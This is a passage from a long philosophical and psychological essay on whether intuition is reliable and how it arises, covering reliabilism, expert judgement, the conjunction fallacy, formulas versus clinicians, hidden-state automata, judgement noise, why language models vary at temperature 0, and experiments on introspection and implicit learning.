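All three can fail the standard of stated reasons, yet it would be strange to call the sexer irrational, so failing that standard can't be what is wrong with Norman. One difference between them is that the sexer knows she is nearly always right about chicks. This gives her a reason to trust her judgement, though it doesn't describe how she reached it. A weaker standard could require only a reason of this kind, and every intuition with a known good record would meet it. So even if BonJour is right about Norman, the case doesn't support the argument from unstated reasons.

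He may still be right that reliability is not enough. Goldman shares the intuition that people like Norman and Truetemp lack knowledge, but tries to explain it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes his later proposal that people keep mental lists of belief-forming processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and compare new cases with those lists. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, such as extrasensory perception, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even to readers who have just learned that his power works. This theory is about how people decide to call a belief justified, and it leaves open whether Norman's belief is justified.

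Jack Lyons changes the theory instead. He proposes that a belief not based on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that has hidden steps and developed from both learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets this condition, but Norman's power doesn't if readers are right to imagine that it came from something like a recent accident with radioactive waste. The chicken sexer's trained eye presumably meets it too, which is an attractive result. Because the condition requires hidden steps, it is almost the opposite of the standard that requires stated reasons.

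Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, argues that Truetemp is not reliable. In Lehrer's description, the device first puts a thought into Truetemp's head, and Truetemp then accepts it. People who have an odd thought normally stop to consider where it came from, using whatever they can bring to mind. Truetemp can bring nothing to mind that would help him check the thought, but he accepts it anyway. If the device began to read too high, he would be stuck with false beliefs, so he is lucky that it works. Nagel concludes that there is "nothing wrong with blind reliability", even where it would be wrong to endorse the result on reflection.

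One could give the device a safety switch that turns it off whenever it stops being accurate. Nagel replies that acceptance, as people know it from their own thinking, works on conscious material, and that such a switch has nothing to do with acceptance. This reply seems weaker than her first point. It may explain why readers distrust the improved Truetemp, but the switch makes the whole process reliable by design.

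These arguments also depend on intuitions about Truetemp, which are not very stable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, found that people were more or less willing to say that he knows the temperature depending on which cases they had just read. Other philosophers question BonJour's assumptions about rationality. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that these assumptions rest on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that BonJour wrongly assumes that a person's own point of view is easy to separate from his psychological processes.

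Another thought experiment suggests that a judgement can be rational without being reliable. A demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but the objects they seem to see do not exist. Their perceptual beliefs are false, but they seem just as reasonable as we are. Some reliabilists answer that the victims use processes that are reliable in our world, if not in theirs. Others deny that the victims' beliefs are justified. In either case, reliability alone does not capture everything people mean by "rational". In a recent survey of reliabilism, Beddor sees promise in combining the theory with a requirement about evidence.

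### Intuitions that learn

If rationality involves evidence as well as reliability, it matters whether intuition can respond to evidence. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that it can. He responds to psychologists and philosophers who trace moral intuitions to fast, automatic responses of the affective system, the part of the mind responsible for feelings. In their view, a situation triggers a feeling in a fixed way. Railton holds that neuroscience research suggests the affective system is instead a flexible learning system.

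The simplest models of such learning have a single rule. The system predicts the value of an outcome, compares the prediction with what happens, and shifts its next prediction by some fraction of the difference. If it predicted 10, got 4 and corrects by half, it will predict 7 next time. A woman whose charming colleague keeps letting her down might learn in this way to feel uneasy at his compliments, long before she has put the pattern into words. Her unease would be a response to evidence, and it would fade if he began to keep his promises. She could therefore meet the standard of responsiveness even if she couldn't state a reason.

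The psychologist Joshua Greene agrees that some moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning. But he expects even well-trained intuitions to fail often where moral philosophy is most needed, in cases that divide people from each other or pull one person in two directions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that philosophers who appeal to moral intuitions still have to give reasons for trusting them. Both objections seem sound, because learning depends on good feedback. The colleague's broken promises correct the woman's expectations, but it is hard to say what would correct a mistaken intuition about, for example, the rights of future people.

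### When expert intuition is reliable

Feedback is also central to the best-known answer to the question of when to trust professionals. Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein had studied people who use it well, such as firefighters. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition:

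- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can detect and what happens next.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, and so does an infant with an infection. A share price probably doesn't, since traders would already have acted on any public sign that it would rise. A situation can be regular and still uncertain. Poker, for example, meets the first condition because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though she loses many hands.

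James Shanteau's 1992 review of the professions fits this pattern fairly well. He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually patchy in this way, which is another reason to ask about particular judgements rather than about a person's intuition in general.

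Experience cannot make up for an irregular environment. Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts who made long-term political and economic forecasts, and found after fifteen years that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and confirmed his intuitions, so his record would have looked excellent.

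People also cannot tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he came to know each one. The training school's figures showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, even when that information is poor. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to assess an intuition by looking at the environment and the judge's history of learning, and to give little weight to the judge's confidence.

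### The Linda problem

Perhaps the most famous experiment on the errors of intuition concerns a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

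Samuels and Stich report that 89% of people without training in statistics, and 85% of a group of Stanford graduate students who had studied decision science, ranked Linda being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller. This can't be right, because the probability that she is both a bank teller and a feminist is the probability that she is a bank teller multiplied by the probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller. The second number is at most 1, so the product can't be larger than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

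The usual objection is that people who see both statements may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement. Among bank tellers who fit her description, those active in the movement could well outnumber those who are not, so on this reading people's ranking is coherent and the experimenters were wrong to score it as an error.

People also make the mistake less often when the question asks for counts. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement, only about 10% got it wrong. Evolutionary psychologists take this as evidence that the mind handles counts better than the probability of a single event, because our ancestors encountered information as counts. But asking for counts may also stop people from reading "bank tellers" as "bank tellers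 who are not feminists", so the drop does not show which explanation is right.

A medical problem supports the idea about counts more clearly, because it involves no such pair of statements. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? If the test never misses a case, then among 1,000 people it will be positive for the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. In a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School, only 18% gave an answer close to 2%, and 45% said 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby put the problem to people in terms of counts, 76% got it right.

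Linda doesn't exist, so nobody can check an answer about her against the facts. The experiment tests coherence, and a person could fail it and still judge real acquaintances well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of Kahneman's, prefers a standard close to reliability, which he calls ecological rationality. Under this standard, a way of judging is rational if it is quick and accurate in the environments it suits. Part of their dispute is therefore about which standard to apply, and more experiments like this one won't settle that part.

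### Experts against formulas

Comparisons with statistical formulas test how reliable judgements are, because they check the judgements against outcomes. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted things like success at college or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had and were more accurate in almost every case. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

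An experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests why. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then built a formula that multiplied each score by its weight and added the results, much as a unit in a neural network does. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

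Each formula only approximated one clinician's own habits, so its greater accuracy can't have come from more knowledge of psychosis. Kahneman and Klein see human inconsistency as the only plausible explanation. A clinician may judge the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same result.

These results count against intuition more in some settings than in others. Most of the studies in Grove's collection concern outcomes that are hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. People usually find good cues when the cues are plain and feedback is quick. Formulas also do better when a task is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention, as with automatic trains at airports. Building a formula requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly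 stable conditions. A nurse with an unusual patient may have none of these, but a bank deciding on ordinary personal loans has all of them. A loan officer there who prefers her gut feeling to a better formula is hard to defend on the standard of reliability, even if her feeling is right more often than not.

### When less calculation works better

Gigerenzer argues that intuition often succeeds because it ignores information. IAI's *Intuition vs Reason* gives his account of how a baseball outfielder catches a ball. The player adjusts his running speed so that the ball seems to keep moving in a straight line across his field of vision, and he reaches the right place without estimating the ball's speed or path. If Gigerenzer is right, the LessWrong post was wrong to infer that the catcher's brain does something like Newtonian physics, though it may still be right that the brain computes something.

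Another of his examples is the question of whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more people. Foreigners who have heard only of Detroit tend to choose it, and they are right. Recognition works here because people hear more about large cities, but it would mislead them about a small town with a famous festival. The IAI article also reports that Gigerenzer beat expert traders with a portfolio of shares chosen by name recognition. This is much weaker evidence, because if share prices are as unpredictable as Kahneman and Klein believe, some portfolios will beat the experts by luck, however the shares were chosen.

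In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a larger test. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as city populations and school drop-out rates, to compare ways of deciding which of two items scores higher. A rule called take-the-best goes through the cues in order, starting with the one that has been right most often, and decides using only the first cue that distinguishes the two items. They mainly compared it with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the cue weights that best fit past cases.

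Regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75% on the data used to set them up. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Regression's weights partly reflected chance patterns in the first sample that did not recur in the second.

The margin is small, and a different set of problems might reverse it. Still, the result shows that a fuller calculation is not automatically more reliable, so a quick judgement is not irrational merely because it leaves information out. The researchers ran take-the-best on a computer, so the result does not show that people's intuitions follow that rule. Luke Muehlhauser lists experiments on people in a LessWrong post, and their findings are mixed. Basketball experts who spontaneously predicted tournament results did better than those who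 had to deliberate carefully, but deliberation worked better when people estimated quantities or judged their chances in a raffle.

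## Deterministic systems with hidden state

A judge's record shows how far to trust her intuitions but not what kind of process produces them. In its strictest form, the hidden-computation view holds that the process is a deterministic machine with hidden state. Two equations define such a machine:

- next state = f(state, input)
- output = g(state, input)

The state is everything inside the machine that can affect what it does now or later. Both f and g give exactly one result for each combination of state and input. In the nurse's case, the input might be what she sees and hears at the cot, the state might include her memories and tiredness, and the output would be her judgement.

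The same input can therefore lead to different outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example with three states, using a slightly simpler definition in which the output depends only on the state. The machine shows a 0 or a 1 at the start and again after each input. If someone enters a, a and b, it shows 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on its starting state. A person who knew only the inputs might well think it was behaving randomly.

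We can model someone who can state her judgement but not the steps behind it by adding a third equation, report = r(output). Two states that give the same output then always give the same report. The state is hidden from the machine's own report, but an engineer might be able to open the case and read it. Conversely, someone who silently counts to ten before answering hides the count from others but can report it afterwards. The hidden-computation view requires only that the steps be missing from the person's own report, and experiments on introspection try to test whether they are.

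### A counter with four positions

Suppose a machine contains a counter that moves from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, one step each time someone presses a button. The machine prints "yes" at 0 and 3, and "no" at 1 and 2.

| Counter | Previous answer | Answer now | Next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

Someone who sees only the latest answer can only guess the next one. After a "yes", the counter is equally likely to be at 0 or at 3, so the next answer is equally likely to be "no" or "yes". The odds are also even after a "no". But someone who remembers the last two answers can predict the next one every time, because each pair of successive answers occurs at only one position of the counter. For example, two yeses in a row mean that the counter is at 0 and that "no" comes next.

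The machine's report that it has just printed "yes" gives no more information than that single answer. If the machine stored its recent answers and could use them in its report, it could calculate where the counter was, but only in the way an outsider would. Similarly, a doctor might discover from her own records that she is stricter before lunch.

### Memory as a substitute for observation

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagines two people studying a box that behaves in a certain way only when its input is α and an internal part, Z, is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input was μ one step earlier. The first observer can see Z and explains the behaviour by Z's present state. The second can't see Z, but predicts the behaviour equally well by checking whether μ came just before α. The second observer says that the box has a memory, while the first says that there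 is no need to mention the past. Ashby thinks they needn't disagree, because the first is describing the box with Z and the second is describing it without Z.

In his everyday example, a visitor sees a friend's dog rush to a corner and cringe when a car goes past. The visitor finds this inexplicable until the friend tells him that the dog was run over by a car six months ago. He needs to know about the accident to explain the behaviour only because he can't see everything in the dog's brain.

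Ashby concludes that memory is a concept observers use to make up for what they cannot see, rather than something a system simply has or lacks. This goes a little far, since the accident presumably did leave a trace in the dog. The observer determines only whether an explanation has to mention the accident.

Michael Redmond is like the observer who can't see Z, except that Z is in his own head. He explains his feeling about a Go position by his past study, but a complete description of his brain today could explain it without mentioning the past.

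Ashby also observes that a system can seem miraculous when some of its variables are hidden, as in a conjuring trick, and suggests that the brain's foresight and intelligence may seem miraculous for this reason. If so, it is easy to understand why the young Redmond took intuition for divine inspiration. But this only explains how a mechanism could feel like inspiration, and we need other evidence to establish that intuition has such a mechanism.

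### What observation cannot settle

The second observer succeeded because the box was simple and someone had told him what to look for. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of observations can identify a completely unknown machine. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the proof. Any rule that fits the observations could be the complete rule of a machine with only the states observed so far, or part of the rule of a larger machine. Observations can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states but never that it has no more.

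For example, an observer can't be sure that she understands the counter after 1,000 presses of the button. A machine with an extra part that makes it print only "no" from press 1,001 onwards would have given the same 1,000 answers. One more press could rule out that machine, but not a similar one that changes at press 1,002.

Some differences between machines would not show up after any number of presses. An eight-position counter that prints the four answers twice in each cycle behaves exactly like the four-position counter. Calude and colleagues prove that among all the machines with a given behaviour there is a smallest one, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Behaviour alone can identify at most this smallest machine, and the real one may be larger.

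Psychologists who study only a nurse's judgements therefore cannot prove that their model of her intuition is complete. Fields stresses that scientists can still build and test models despite the theorem. The theorem also applies only if the observer knows nothing about the machine in advance. If an observer knew that the button machine had at most four states, eight answers would determine all the later ones, because a machine that small must start repeating itself within four steps.

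### The triviality objection

It is also too easy to find a deterministic machine that fits a finite set of observations. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results, a machine with a counter and a stored copy of the list can print them in order, one per press. The machine is deterministic and reproduces the record perfectly, but we learn nothing about coins from it. Fields makes the formal point that a machine whose rule is just a list of the observed changes can represent any finite record of distinct states.

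The same trick would work for a nurse's judgements or for those of a genuinely inspired prophet. So if the hidden-computation view is only that some deterministic process with enough hidden state could have produced a person's intuitions, it would be true whatever judgements she made. The objection is correct about this version of the view. To be informative about intuition in particular, the view has to limit the size of the process, its speed or the way it learns.

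Limiting a machine's size can rule out specific patterns of judgement. Suppose a nurse attends to 20 signs, each either present or absent. A machine that stored a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations could match any pattern of judgements. A smaller machine could store just 21 numbers, a weight for each sign and a threshold, and raise the alarm when the weights of the signs present add up to more than the threshold. But if the other signs stay the same, this machine can't raise the alarm when exactly one of two signs is present and stay silent when both or neither are. If the total is not above the threshold with neither sign but is above it with either one alone, both weights must be positive, so the total is also above the threshold with both. If a nurse's judgements followed the pattern this machine can't produce, the machine would be the wrong model of her.

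We can also rule out a theory if the process it describes would be too slow. For example, if chicken sexers compared each chick with every one they remember, one at a time, they would probably be much slower than they are.

If the hidden state must come from a person's experience or inheritance, people will have skilled intuitions only where they or their ancestors could have picked up the relevant information. The poor record of stockbrokers fits this prediction. A woman who regularly named winning lottery numbers in advance would be strong evidence against it, although a machine with a long enough stored list could reproduce her record.

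The separate-faculty view faces the same objection. A faculty that grasps truths directly is compatible with any record of successes, and its defenders can always blame failures on inattention. They, too, need to say what the faculty can't do.

### Right and wrong machines

Strong evidence that intuition is deterministic would not show that it is reliable. Suppose a warehouse receives deliveries in the first and last of every four shifts, and the manager uses the counter to tell whether one is due. If the counter starts at 0 in the first shift, it is right every time. If it runs one shift behind, it is right half the time, and if it runs two shifts behind, it is always wrong. The three cases have the same functions f and g and differ only in how the hidden state matches the world.

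### Do people give the same answer twice?

People often judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of a doctor or judge who decides differently in the morning than in the afternoon, or on a Monday than on a Wednesday. They call this "occasion noise" in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a short introduction to the book. It is hard to notice in ordinary life because one has to compare several judgements to find it. As Kahneman told The Conversation, nobody can identify noise in a particular judgement.

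Software professionals can give very different estimates when they assess the same task twice. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced professionals to estimate how many hours they would need for 60 programming tasks, six of which appeared twice, in sessions about a month apart. The higher of a person's two estimates for a task exceeded the lower by 71% on average, and the median difference was 50%. One person estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30. All seven gave at least one estimate that was at least double their other estimate for the same task. Pathologists were also inconsistent when they rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice. According to Collins, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.63, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together.

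Fingerprint examiners did better. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of them after about seven months without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers. When they changed a decision, it was mostly to "inconclusive". The changes were concentrated on certain pairs of prints, and Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases.

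A simple model explains why borderline cases would matter. Suppose an examiner declares a match when her sense of the similarity between two prints is above 70 on some internal scale, and this sense drifts by two points from month to month. She might change her mind about a pair that scores 71 but never about one that scores 95.

Neither study tested intuition alone. The software professionals had about 12 minutes for each task and could consult the system's documentation, and fingerprint examiners compare prints deliberately. Explicit reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. Grimstad and Jørgensen say they expected some inconsistency because estimating is partly unconscious, but an unconscious process need not be inconsistent. For example, people read a familiar word the same way nearly every time without knowing how they do it.

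The figures also don't show that human judgement is indeterministic. A programmer's hidden state changes in a month, just as the button machine's counter moves between presses. To show that a person was not deterministic, an experimenter would have to restore her whole internal state, present the same case and get a different judgement, which nobody can do. Perfect consistency would not prove determinism either, since a process can include random steps that never change its final answer.

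### Sampling in the mind

One theory treats the variation as part of how people judge. It draws heavily on a 2008 experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants then gave a second, different guess for each question, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was usually closer to the truth than either guess alone.

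Part of this benefit comes from arithmetic. The correct figure for airports was about 32%, so guesses of 20% and 50% are both far off, but their average of 35% is close. If accuracy is measured by squared error, averaging two different guesses always gives a smaller error than the mean of their separate errors. But the average doesn't always beat the better guess. Someone who says 50% and then 60% would do better to keep the first answer. Arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee the finding that averaging improved on people's first guesses, which tended to be more accurate than their second.

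Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance. Among 471 students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for the averages. Among 140 who waited three weeks, the figures were 517, 589 and 467. The gain from averaging looks real, but the evidence that waiting increases it is mixed. In the original study, waiting increased the gain over first guesses but not clearly over second ones, whereas Steegen and colleagues found an increase over second guesses but not clearly over first ones.

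Vul and Pashler's explanation is that a person's knowledge covers a range of possible answers and that each guess is a sample from that range. The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater developed a broader theory, in which the brain deals with uncertainty by drawing samples rather than calculating with probabilities. *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* offers a philosophical version, in which a woman can think rain is likely without having a number for its probability in her head, as long as rainy possibilities come up often when she considers what might happen.

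*Mental Sampling in Social Judgment* gives the example of predicting whether a friend will be late. Suppose someone can remember ten occasions, and the friend was late on seven of them. If they recall one occasion at random and go by that, they will predict "late" 70% of the time, and two separate predictions will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If they recall five, possibly including repeats, and go with the majority, two predictions will disagree about 27% of the time. The theory therefore predicts that judgements vary less when people can draw more samples, and the paper sets out to test this.

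The guessing experiment supports the theory only indirectly. It shows that people can produce another informative answer, but because the instructions required a different second guess, it doesn't show how often they would have changed their answer unprompted. It also doesn't show that the second answer came from a random draw, since a person might deliberately look for a reason why her first guess was too high.

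Even if the mind does sample, it could be deterministic. Computers usually draw samples using a deterministic rule whose output looks random. For example, a rule might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. The current number is the hidden state, and it determines the next one. Practical generators use much larger numbers, but many work on the same principle.

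### Why language models vary

Formulas are more consistent than clinicians. Kahneman told Contagious, in *Expert Perspectives*, that consistency is the main advantage of rules and algorithms. But people who use language models often get different answers to the same question.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

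A language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

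The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the researchers repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for the differences, which was that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

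They traced the variation to other people's requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. A user who sends the same prompt twice may land in batches of different sizes and get slightly different probabilities. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen only when two are almost tied, but after that the rest of the text may diverge. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same results, but it looks random to a user because she can't see the other requests. The hidden variable here is part of the server's input rather than its state.

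When the researchers made the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But this method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, even an improved version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models.

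The case shows that a deterministic system can look random even to people who know its rules well. It is weak evidence about brains, because the researchers could prove their explanation by controlling the hidden variable, and psychologists cannot hold everything in a brain fixed.

### Dropping "deterministic"

If some steps in the brain are truly random, the first equation needs another term: next state = f(state, input, chance). The output equation may need one too. Most of the hidden-computation view would still hold, because the process would still compute and its steps could still be inaccessible to consciousness. A process with random steps can also be very reliable. For example, measuring 1,000 residents picked at random gives a good estimate of the average height in a city.

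On this view, however, we can no longer claim that a person in exactly the same state, faced with the same case, would always judge it the same way. We also lose a reason to keep looking for causes. The researchers at Thinking Machines Lab found the effect of batch size because they would not accept that the variation was just noise, and a psychologist who assumes determinism has a similar reason to ask what changed between Monday and Wednesday. But she can look for causes without assuming she will always find one.

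Judgements alone could never confirm that intuition is deterministic, because any finite record from a process with random steps could also have come from a deterministic one that stored all the random numbers from the start. If the brain turned out to use chance, that would do little to support the view that intuition is a separate faculty, since a random step is no closer to direct apprehension than a fixed one. A more serious objection would be that no computation, with or without random steps, could produce certain intuitions. Some philosophers have claimed this about mathematics.

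## Evidence that judgements arise without conscious access

People's access to the steps behind their intuitions is easier to test than determinism, because an experimenter can change something that affects a judgement and then ask the person what affected it. The best-known attempt is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). It borrows an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which someone asked for their mother's maiden name usually has the answer at once but cannot say how they came up with it. People do, however, have plenty to say about why they chose a job or like a neighbour. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether people arrive at those explanations by observing their own minds.

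### Mistaken explanations

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". The preference for the right-most item was weaker among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson found both effects by accident, after failing to influence people with smells.

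In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported any effect, and for one, 2.44 times as many students reported an effect as the pair was estimated to have influenced.

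People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes such choices. A shopper credits the stockings' quality because quality is a plausible reason to choose them. These theories are often correct, so the explanations often are too, but a stranger could have given the same ones.

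Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an objection that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. People in Nisbett and Wilson's study usually looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, she will choose the last one. Position then matters only because it sets the order in which she looks, and she is right to say that she was comparing quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shopper lacked access to her reasons, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask her about the comparison and hear her deny making it.

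This is a good objection to the stockings study but a weaker one to the detergent study. Liking the box may explain why a student was happy with "Tide" as an answer, but not why the word came to mind more often after "ocean-moon". Newell and Shanks could reply that the word pair is a remote cause, like a mother's forgotten advice that left someone believing spinach is healthy. But the hidden-computation view is about how an answer comes to mind, so a cause of this kind supports it.

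Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledge that the studies show only that people's access was too poor for accurate answers seconds or minutes later, not that careful training could never improve it. Later research cited by Newell and Shanks found that people explain and predict their own responses better than observers can. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may defend introspection against the stockings study, but a person who observed herself deciding and knew nothing of the causes still could not say where her intuition came from.

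### Artificial grammars

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967. *Implicit learning* describes his procedure, in which participants study strings of letters without being told that the strings follow rules. The strings come from a finite-state grammar, which is a small machine, rather like the counter with four positions, that produces a letter each time it changes state. Participants then have to sort new strings, half of which are grammatical.

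For example, a grammar might require every string to start with T, continue with one or more Ps, and end in X or VS, so TPPX would be grammatical and TXP would not. If people sort such strings correctly more than half the time but cannot state the rules, they seem to have learned the grammar unconsciously. Reber (a different Reber), Batterink and colleagues recount in *Implicit Learning* that the original participants became sensitive to the grammar's structure, seemingly without any awareness that there were rules. The procedure was meant as a laboratory version of language learning, and native speakers are in much the same position when a sentence sounds wrong to them but they cannot say why.

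But participants may not have learned the grammar. Someone who remembers that TP, PP, PX, PV and VS occurred in the strings she studied can reject TXP because she has never seen TX. She can do this consciously and still be unable to state the rules when an experimenter asks for them. She would wrongly accept PPVS, which contains only familiar pairs but doesn't start with T, as the grammar requires. *Synthetic grammar learning* tested strings of this kind, with permitted pairs in forbidden places, and found that people judged them extremely poorly, although better than chance. In another of its experiments, the pairs that people could consciously recognise were enough to account for their performance on a standard test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's assessments of isolated parts of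 strings could account for how they sorted whole ones.

The 50% baseline is also a problem, because grammatical strings may look more grammatical even to people who have never studied examples. An obvious remedy is to compare trained participants with untrained ones, but *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* concludes that this comparison is methodologically unsound. The grammar experiments show that people can sort strings without being able to state the rule that generated them, which is unsurprising if they never used that rule.

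### The Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player turns over 100 cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100 in play money, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. On average, ten cards from A or B pay $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from C or D pay $500 and lose $250, so a player should learn to prefer C and D.

Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported the best-known results in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They measured how much players of a card game sweated before each choice, and paused after 20 cards and then after every 10 to ask what players knew and felt about the game. According to The Seattle Times (1997), all ten healthy players had a hunch by about card 50 that decks A and B were riskier, and seven could explain the best strategy by card 80. The other three never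 could, but still chose well. Bechara and colleagues also reported that players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from them, before they had even a hunch. They concluded that unconscious emotional signals, which they call somatic markers, had guided the players.

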